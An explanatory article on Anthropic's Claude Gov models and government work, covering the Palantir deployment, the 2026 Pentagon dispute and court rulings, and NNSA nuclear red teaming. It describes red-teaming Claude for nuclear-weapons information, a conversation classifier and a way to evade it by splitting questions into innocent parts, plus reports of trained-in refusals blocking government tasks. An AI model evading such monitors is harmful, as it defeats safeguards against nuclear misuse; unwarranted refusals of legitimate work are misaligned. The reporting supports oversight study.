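# Claude Gov and Anthropic's Work with the US Government

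## How Claude entered classified networks through Palantir and Amazon

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 with the stated aim of developing AI safely. Its main product is Claude, which it first released in March 2023. Claude is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. It answers questions, summarises documents and writes code, and it can carry out longer tasks when a customer connects it to other software.

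US government agencies have used Claude since 2024. Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and Amazon's cloud business brought it to defence and intelligence agencies, which began using it through Palantir in November of that year. Anthropic later built special models, called Claude Gov, for classified work. It also worked with the Department of Energy on nuclear risks and offered Claude to civilian agencies for $1. In February 2026, a dispute over what the Pentagon could do with Claude ended with President Trump ordering every federal agency to stop using it. The dispute grew out of the kind of usage terms that Anthropic had attached to the work through Palantir.

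### Security levels and product names

Officials cannot paste classified documents into the public version of Claude, because the text would travel over the internet to commercial servers that are not authorised to hold it. The government authorises whole computing environments for information at particular levels of sensitivity, so a model must run inside an authorised environment before anyone can use it on protected data.

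FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the main scheme for unclassified data, and its strictest level is FedRAMP High. The Pentagon has its own scale, called Impact Levels. Claude obtained FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5 on Amazon's cloud in 2025. Anthropic describes these as the highest certifications for sensitive but unclassified data. Secret material needs Impact Level 6 (IL6), which covers data up to one level below top secret, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024).

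Anthropic has two government products with similar names. Claude Gov is a set of custom models built "exclusively for U.S. national security customers" who work in classified environments, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. Claude for Government is a FedRAMP High product that Anthropic sells to agencies and their contractors for unclassified work. Press reports often confuse the two. Two federal court rulings in 2026 also used the name Claude Gov for the product in Anthropic's August 2025 deal with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies. The reseller's page, Carahsoft's *Anthropic Solutions for the Public Sector*, instead lists Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government. Anthropic's product page, *Claude for government*, adds to the confusion by using that phrase as the heading for everything the company sells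 to the government, including Claude Gov.

### Three layers of restriction

Anthropic restricts the public version of Claude in three ways, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a March ruling in the lawsuit that followed the Pentagon dispute. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, which leads Claude to refuse some requests. It runs safeguards alongside the model that detect harmful activity in real time and can stop it. And its usage policy contractually bars customers from using Claude for certain purposes.

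These layers fail in different ways. A model may refuse a request no matter who makes it, while a contract depends on the customer honoring it or on someone noticing a breach. The difference matters on classified networks because much of the technical protection is lost there. The August ruling in the same case, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), sets out the undisputed facts about Claude Gov. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the case, adds some detail on how the model behaves.

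| Layer | Public Claude | Claude Gov |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Refuses a range of harmful requests | Refuses less, for example when handling classified documents or analysing threats |
| Real-time safeguards | Detect harmful activity and can block it | Record a risk score for each prompt; cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Usage policy | Standard terms, which Anthropic monitors and enforces | Looser terms, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing |

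So for the Pentagon, the limits on use were promises on paper. Anthropic had begun rewriting those promises well before Claude Gov existed.

### The exceptions of June 2024

Anthropic's ordinary *Usage Policy* prohibits much of an intelligence agency's routine work. The current version, for example, bars customers from tracking people without their consent by monitoring their movements, communications or associations, even by analysing data that others have already collected. Anthropic told the court that civilian customers may not use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, even when a government has collected it lawfully.

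In June 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced that Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet were available in Amazon's marketplace for the US intelligence community and in GovCloud, Amazon's cloud region for government customers. The post also disclosed contractual exceptions that let "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it.

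The rest of the general policy was to stay in force. Anthropic specifically named the bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations, and a companion help page added the ban on domestic surveillance. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a grade on Anthropic's own scale of how dangerous a model's abilities are. That level excluded any system the company judged would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic would decide which agencies qualified and said it would consider, among other factors, their willingness to stay in dialogue with the company.

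The terms changed over time. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 the policy that the Pentagon's suppliers had accepted permitted intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 list, unless "malicious" was never meant to cover government-authorised hacking. Throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov, the terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

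### The partnership of November 2024

On 7 November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude on classified systems. Each of the companies involved supplied a part:

- Anthropic supplied the Claude 3 and 3.5 models. These were the families it was selling commercially at the time; the Pentagon did not start using Claude Gov until March 2025.
- Palantir supplied its AI Platform, or AIP, which connects language models to an organisation's own records and software. It also supplied the environment with IL6 accreditation.
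- Amazon Web Services supplied the cloud underneath that environment, along with SageMaker, its service for running machine-learning models.

An analyst using this arrangement works in Palantir's software and may never see Anthropic's name. When the analyst asks a question, the platform sends it to Claude with relevant records from the agency's data, then shows the answer in the same software. The secret records can stay inside the accredited environment throughout. Claude had gone live on the platform earlier that month.

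The companies described Claude's tasks in general terms. It would process large amounts of complex data quickly, identify patterns and trends, help review and prepare documents, and help officials make better-informed decisions when time was short, "while preserving their decision-making authorities". The only result the companies cited came from the private sector. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, reported that an American insurer had used 78 AI agents built on AIP and Claude to cut a two-week underwriting process to three hours. That is some evidence that the combination works on paperwork, but not that it works for intelligence analysis, where sources may be lying and a wrong answer can be much harder to detect.

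A later BGR article, *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*, reports that Pentagon staff mostly used Claude to sort through large amounts of raw intelligence, and that they accessed Claude through Palantir interfaces such as Maven, a battlefield-management system. Anthropic's public usage policy now prohibits battlefield management, so this kind of work would have depended on the special terms.

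Anthropic needed Palantir mainly for its accreditation. Palantir and Amazon were among the few companies that held IL6 accreditation from the Defense Information Systems Agency. According to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI*, companies that had already mastered the government's contracting requirements had a head start in selling it AI. By comparison, the Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for a Top Secret facility clearance of its own.

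The agencies were therefore Palantir's customers. The announcement did not name any of them or give a price, and the companies did not publish the contract. But Anthropic told the court that it had reached classified systems from 2024 by partnering with other contractors, and that it made its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office only in 2025. Holmes, Muppidi and colleagues likewise wrote in *Anthropic-Palantir Partnership at Risk After Pentagon Decision* that Anthropic had served the government through Palantir for more than a year. Under this arrangement, the platform partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work, and Anthropic could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

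### Anthropic's reasons

Kate Earle Jensen, then Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, said in the announcement that the company was proud to bring "responsible AI solutions to U.S. classified environments". She predicted that Claude would "dramatically improve intelligence analysis" and make agencies more efficient. Her statement was a sales pitch, and it did not explain why a company founded on worries about AI would want the military as a customer.

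Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had come closer to an answer a month earlier in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which argued that democracies should form a coalition and stay ahead of autocracies in AI. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes a passage saying the coalition would "use AI to achieve robust military superiority (the stick)". The carrot was a share in the benefits of powerful AI, offered to a widening circle of countries in return for their support. On this view, supplying American defence agencies is part of making AI go well, because someone will have the strongest military AI and it should be a democracy.

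The argument assumes that the democracies in question will use the advantage well and that racing for it does not make the technology more dangerous. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that the strategy was fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests, whatever one's ethical preferences. Amodei later qualified the principle in a January 2026 essay, arguing, as The Decoder reported, that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Current Affairs still called the division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic".

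### The first critics

The partnership drew criticism within a day. Creative Collaboration's *Claude AI to process secret government data through new Palantir deal* (2024), a repost of an Ars Technica report, cited the news site Futurism, which said the deal seemed to conflict with Anthropic's "good guy" image. People who work on AI safety debated the deal in more detail on online forums, and Anthropic employees joined in.

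One employee who defended the deal openly stated the conflict of interest and had shown the text to the company before posting it. The employee argued that anyone who takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously has to engage with the US government, that keeping AI away from the government was unworkable, and that intelligence analysis was an acceptable use. The employee also argued that safety advocates should concentrate on catastrophes and not try to rule out every misuse by the state. Some regular critics of Anthropic agreed. Others thought the realistic alternative was an intelligence agency building its own models, but disagreed about whether that would be worse. At least one participant thought bureaucracy could have delayed military AI for years if companies like Anthropic had stayed away.

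Opponents replied that the announcement didn't limit Claude to intelligence analysis. They asked what would stop American agencies, which have run disinformation campaigns abroad, from using Claude for the next one. A second Anthropic employee checked internally and reported that the June exceptions, including their ban on disinformation, still applied to the partnership. The critics then pointed out that Anthropic had introduced foreign intelligence analysis with the phrase "for example", which left room for unpublished exceptions. Anthropic could have settled the matter by promising to publish every exception. The critics had no evidence of a hidden exception for disinformation, and none has surfaced since, but the looser terms of January 2026 show that they were right to be wary in general. One of them had predicted that usage policies would loosen when there was enough money in it. That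 was only partly right, since Anthropic gave up a good deal but refused to drop its last two limits even when refusing put its government business at risk.

The critics' objection about verification has held up best. They argued that if every use of the model is classified, Anthropic cannot know whether an agency is keeping to the contract, especially when the model runs on Amazon's hardware. They proposed letting a few Anthropic employees inspect how agencies used the model. The facts the court recorded in 2026 closely match this concern, since Anthropic could neither see the risk scores nor enforce its terms by technical means. These facts show that Anthropic was badly placed to detect a violation, but not that any agency committed one.

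Some participants argued that a system trained for adversarial or lethal work might be harder to keep safe in general, and that some autonomous weapons would make it easier to stage a coup or lose human control over AI. Defenders answered that reading intelligence reports is very different from doing such work or operating such weapons. That reply seems fair for the deal as announced, because the agencies were getting models that Anthropic had trained for ordinary customers.

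Palantir was itself a contested choice of partner. Critics in 2024 associated its software with policing and with the automated selection of military targets. Outside groups and Palantir's own employees have protested its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations, and civil liberties organisations accuse the company of helping the government conduct surveillance. Palantir points to its ethics hotline for staff and its privacy and civil liberties team, which Fortune (2026) described as a mix of engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists who build privacy protections into its products. Anthropic's usage terms could not settle the objections to Palantir, because they covered only what customers did with Claude, not the rest of Palantir's business.

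## Claude Gov and its removal from the Pentagon

Anthropic announced Claude Gov on 6 June 2025, about three months after the Pentagon started using it through Anthropic's partners' platforms. Anthropic said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had already deployed the models. It suggested strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment as possible uses.

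By Anthropic's account, Claude Gov differs from the ordinary models in four ways:

- It refuses less often when the material is classified.
- It has a better grasp of documents and context from intelligence and defence.
- It is stronger in languages and dialects that matter to national security.
- It interprets complex cybersecurity data better, for use in intelligence analysis.

Any customer might want a model that is better at languages or at reading documents. The lower refusal rate is more unusual, because Anthropic had to relax some of the caution it trains into the public versions of Claude.

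### Why ordinary Claude refuses classified documents

AI companies train public chatbots on the assumption that the user could be anyone. The model receives only text, so it cannot check whether the person pasting in a document marked "Top Secret" is a cleared analyst or someone who stole it. A secret document on the public internet is almost always somewhere it shouldn't be, so refusing is the cautious choice. On a classified network, refusing for that reason is a mistake, because secret markings are routine and administrators have already checked who may log in. The subject matter also causes problems, because an intelligence report about a bomb plot or a hacking campaign can look a lot like a request for help with one.

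Anthropic dealt with this by fine-tuning existing models, which means training them further. It told the court that the resulting models are also less likely to refuse requests to use them for military operations, and that it had built them using direct feedback from national security agencies about their needs. Anthropic also had money at stake. Before the dispute, it expected its whole public-sector business to reach several hundred million dollars of recurring revenue in 2026 and billions within five years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

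The looser government terms still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon used Claude Gov under them for months without any recorded objection.

### Safety testing and training principles

Anthropic said in its announcement that Claude Gov had undergone "the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models", but the announcement included no results. In its 2026 complaint, Anthropic said more vaguely that the models undergo rigorous testing consistent with its commitment to responsible AI.

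Even at face value, the original claim covers only the testing procedure, not the results. Safety tests for language models often count how many harmful requests a model refuses, and Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to refuse less, so the same test could produce quite a different score. An outsider would want to know which refusals Anthropic removed and how it made sure the model kept the others. Anthropic told the court that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans, the two uses that later caused the break with the Pentagon.

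Before a new Claude model goes into operational use, the Pentagon and the cloud providers also run their own security tests and evaluations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this work, so it is a check independent of the developer. But the Pentagon mainly needs to know whether the model does its job, and it may not look very hard for the harms that worried Anthropic.

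It is also unclear which principles Anthropic trains Claude Gov to follow. The company trains its models on a "constitution", a document setting out the values and character it wants Claude to have. But Anthropic says the constitution it published in January 2026 covers its general-access models, and Claude Gov is not one of them. Anthropic may train Claude Gov on the same text, an edited version or something else.

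### The $200 million agreement and the two refusals

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar agreements with the same ceiling. Anthropic was to help the Pentagon identify uses for AI and eventually design a prototype service. In August the company set up a national security advisory council.

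That autumn the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, and soon extended the demand to every existing and future deployment. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human oversight.

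Amodei had different reasons for the two refusals. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables practices that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could resolve his objection to autonomous warfare, but even a perfect model would resolve only part of his objection to surveillance, because he also thought the law had fallen behind the technology.

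In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms. He also acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and promised to help it switch suppliers if it wished.

The Pentagon's case was about who decides how the military uses Anthropic's technology. Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, made the argument in operational terms in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), writing of the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its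 technology".

Emil Michael's account of the negotiations gives that worry some support. Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and a principal negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably see it as asking a supplier for permission in the middle of an operation. Anthropic says it later proposed contract language that expressly disclaimed any authority over how the government conducts its missions.

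### The president's order and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, and also to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

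On the afternoon of 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later admitted in court that this ban on all business had no legal effect. Their counsel answered "I don't know" when asked why Hegseth had announced it.

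Negotiations continued. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that, having seen the latest draft, he thought they were "very close". That evening Anthropic received Hegseth's formal notice that it had been designated a supply chain risk. The Pentagon made two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases in different courts. No American company had previously received the designation that Anthropic challenged in California.

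Michael set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He objected to Anthropic's terms, to the "approval role" he believed it wanted and to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic put before the court identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

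### Who controls a deployed model

Michael's memo assumed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivering it, perhaps through a backdoor. That would be difficult on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or to Anthropic. A contractor's cloud hosts the model, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, swore that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down there.

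Anthropic also cannot quietly update a deployed model. The model is static and does not drift or degrade by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which must then go through the customer's own tests.

Michael filed another declaration after Ramasamy's and did not dispute any of this. In March the government's lawyer said he was not aware of the Pentagon having any knowledge that Anthropic could change Claude without the Pentagon's consent, and that the department was conducting an audit to find out. By August the government had backed away from the backdoor theory and, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

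But Anthropic still decides how a model behaves before handing it over. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the company on this basis in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The two judges in the majority noted that Anthropic admits to training restrictions into Claude, and found that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". They accepted that the risk could exist without a remote off switch. They reasoned that the Pentagon will want newer models and cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). Each new version gives Anthropic another chance to shape what Claude will refuse.

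This is an accurate description of the technology. A refusal that Anthropic trains into a model remains when the model is installed on the air-gapped network, and an analyst who runs into one at a bad moment cannot switch it off. Testing in advance helps, but nobody can try every possible prompt. Government lawyers argued that a model is "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate it like a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

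There is less evidence about Claude Gov itself. In its briefs in California, the government relied repeatedly on a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some prompts. The agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. The majority also cited Anthropic's constitution for Claude as a source of restrictions built in through training, although Anthropic has said its current constitution is for general-access models.

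The argument also applies to Anthropic's competitors, since any company that trains a model influences what the model will refuse, and any supplier could hide something in the next version. Anthropic differed from them because it had openly refused two uses. The government's case therefore depended on whether it could trust Anthropic, and the courts disagreed about whether distrust was a lawful reason to exclude the company.

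### Two laws and two outcomes

Judge Rita Lin heard the California case. On 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the two designations. She said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

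| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

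The difference in wording between the two laws explains much of the split. Lin found no basis for treating Anthropic as a likely saboteur when it had argued openly for limits in its contract. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower law. But it held that the company's motives did not matter under the 2018 law, and that Anthropic could present a risk even if it shaped Claude's behaviour "with noble intentions".

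Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority read "manipulate" too broadly. Because the word appears in the law beside terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she took it to mean deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, whereas Anthropic had been "honest and upfront" about its restrictions. Her answer to the point about trained-in refusals was that Claude might decline some tasks, but Congress had not written this law to deal with a supplier's open restrictions. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being branded a security threat.

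The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted, and the wording of the laws cannot explain that disagreement. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violates the First Amendment. She relied on the officials' own statements, Michael's complaints about the press and the fact that private talks had stayed respectful. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy on AI safety.

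Each view has some support. Hegseth delivered his ultimatum about the contract term two days before Amodei's public statement, which supports the majority, at least on why the Pentagon stopped using Claude. The dispute over that term does much less to explain why the president barred Anthropic from agencies with no military role, or why Hegseth tried to cut it off from every defence contractor. Lin's explanation fits those measures better, and the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 law.

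The government appealed Lin's March injunction, and the appeals court paused that case to wait for the D.C. Circuit. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case there, arguing that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

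### The phase-out

In early March, before the courts had ruled, the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, or by the start of September. The department also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Lin's injunction did not stop the removal, because it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. The designation under the 2018 law also stayed in force after the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend it.

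Removing Claude was a large job because, when the dispute began, it was reportedly the Pentagon's most widely used advanced AI model and the only one on its classified systems. One official told reporters in February that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle". Michael and the BBC's sources disagree about when Claude was removed from Palantir's Maven system.

What happened in the intelligence agencies is less clear. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model offered for defensive cybersecurity, and according to news reports that Anthropic filed in court, the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while another was removing the company's products as a security risk. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence explaining why it would seek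 such work with a company it considered dangerous. The reports concern Mythos, however, and do not establish that the NSA or any other intelligence agency kept using Claude Gov.

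## Nuclear-risk testing and Claude in the national laboratories

Claude was running on a classified system before Anthropic partnered with Palantir. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, began testing in a Top Secret environment whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. From early 2025 the department's national laboratories also tried Claude as a tool for their scientists, and one laboratory offered it to its entire staff.

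The nuclear-risk testing and the laboratory work need different evidence, although Anthropic tends to present them as one partnership. A model that reveals nothing dangerous about nuclear weapons may still be of no use to a physicist.

### Why Anthropic could not do the testing alone

Reactors and bombs depend on the same physics, so any model that can help with nuclear engineering coursework contains some of the information a weapons programme needs. Judging how much is hard because a tester has to know whether the model's answers about weapon design are right, and the people who know that hold security clearances and cannot discuss it freely with a private company.

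The testing also raises a legal problem, because under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment someone works it out, even from public sources. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a student who designed a bomb on paper in 1976 using only published sources. Officials declared the design classified, so nobody could lawfully circulate it. Anthropic's staff might have been in a similar position if they had got a workable design out of Claude.

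### The red teaming

NNSA's experts red teamed Claude, meaning they tried to make it give dangerous answers. They started with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Amazon's cloud business helped prepare the models for government use. Anthropic believed nobody had used such an advanced model in a top secret environment before.

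Marina Favaro, Anthropic's national security policy lead, said that companies lead in building the models, but the government has "unique expertise" for judging certain national security risks. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, called the testing a "national security imperative". In October 2024, President Biden had told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. The partnership survived the change of president, though Axios had doubted at the time that such partnerships would.

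Anthropic did not disclose the findings. That is easy to defend, since a list of the prompts that worked would help people trying to misuse the model, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the testers found anything. Even if they found nothing, the result would be ambiguous. Claude might have known something dangerous and refused to share it, the testers might have missed the prompts that would have worked, or Claude might not have known enough to be dangerous, which would be reassuring only until a more capable model arrived. Both Sonnet models are now long out of date, so what NNSA learned about them matters mainly for what it and Anthropic built next.

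### How the classifier works

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into concerning and benign ones. Anthropic compared it to an email spam filter. The company and NNSA developed it with the national laboratories in four steps:

1. NNSA used its red teaming to write a list of indicators that separate talk of weapons development from discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with Anthropic.
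2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that works in real time.
3. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA, generated hundreds more like them, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made changes in response and repeated the cycle.

NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could simply give the other its best test material. The artificial prompts solved this problem. Anthropic said that solving it was harder than the technical work.

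Because of this compromise, the classifier was not built to look for any warning sign that NNSA considered too sensitive to list. A question that only a weapons designer would recognise as significant could therefore pass as ordinary physics. However, the classifier's task is easier than the red team's, because it only has to recognise where a conversation is heading, not judge whether Claude's answers are correct.

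Anthropic describes the classifier as a safeguard, a word with an older meaning in nuclear policy. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) defines the purpose of nuclear safeguards as deterring the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting the misuse of nuclear material or technology early. An inspector who finds uranium missing has strong evidence of a weapons programme. A flagged conversation is much weaker evidence, because most people whose conversations are flagged will never handle uranium.

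### What the test figures can support

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of nuclear weapons queries, produced no false positives and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. There were no false positives, so every error was a weapons query that the classifier missed. These misses were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones, and 3.8 ÷ 5.2 is about 73%. In a set of 300, that means about 220 concerning prompts and only about 80 benign ones. The classifier missed about 11 of the concerning prompts.

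Zero false positives in 80 harmless conversations is a good result, but with 95% confidence it rules out only false-positive rates above about 3.7%. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless conversations would still make no errors on 80 of them about one time in twenty (0.963^80 ≈ 0.05).

A rate of a few percent would be a serious problem, because hardly anyone who asks Claude about nuclear matters is trying to build a bomb. Suppose, purely for illustration, that users have a million conversations on nuclear topics and that 100 of these are concerning. At the reported detection rate the classifier catches about 95 of the 100. How useful its flags are then depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate:

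| True false-positive rate | Chance of no errors on 80 benign prompts | False flags per million conversations | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.7% | 5% | About 37,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 45% | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 92% | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99% | About 100 | 49% |

The test can barely distinguish the last two rows, yet one would give reviewers ten times as many false alarms as the other. Anthropic took the result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts, all labelled correctly, to show with the same confidence that the false-positive rate was below even 0.1%.

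The prompts were also easier to classify than real conversations. Anthropic called the results preliminary and acknowledged that its artificial data contained clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, while actual traffic was "more complex and surprising". If the reported figures came from prompts already used to guide the revisions in step four, they would overstate the classifier's performance even more.

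### The classifier on real conversations

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that only discussed the news.

Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second step, hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. A question about enriching uranium may look alarming by itself but like ordinary curiosity when reviewed alongside similar questions prompted by the same headlines. This partly addresses the worry about false positives, since flagging too much matters less if a later step can easily clear most of the mistaken flags. Anthropic did not publish the error rate of the two steps combined.

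The second step cannot help with concerning conversations that the classifier misses. The classifier missed 5.2% of them in the test, and it could well miss more when someone is trying to avoid detection, for example by splitting a weapons question into innocent-looking parts. If Anthropic monitored only a random tenth of its traffic, even a perfect classifier would miss about nine-tenths of the concerning conversations.

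Anthropic cited an unplanned test as evidence that the classifier catches real problems. Some of its red teamers, unaware that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts, and the classifier flagged them. This was a fairer test than one staged for the purpose, but the red teamers were still writing prompts meant to look dangerous, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect a patient and secretive user.

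Axios reported in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* that Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. Adoption is voluntary, but much of the benefit depends on it, because anyone Anthropic blocks can try another company's chatbot.

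### Trial sessions with scientists

On 28 February 2025 the Department of Energy held the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam. About 1,500 scientists at nine national laboratories spent the day trying out models from OpenAI and Anthropic, about 200 of them at Berkeley Lab. Anthropic supplied Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had released that week.

Each scientist gave the models a difficult problem from their own field and recorded the prompts, the answers and an assessment of how the models did, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *National labs, industry host ‘jam session’ to test AI models*. This is a better test than a standard exam in one respect, since the problems were real and the person judging the answer knew the subject. The laboratories also hoped to turn the sessions into benchmark problems for later research.

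Anthropic explained its participation by arguing that AI could compress decades of scientific progress into a few years, and that the event would strengthen America's competitive advantage. It also wanted the scientists' feedback to improve Claude. Anthropic had a sales motive too, which it didn't mention. Laboratories with thousands of employees are attractive customers, and OpenAI was also courting them.

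The published results mostly measure usage. OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* reports more than 4,000 research questions and 20,000 prompts, or about 13 prompts per scientist, but these totals do not show how often the answers were good.

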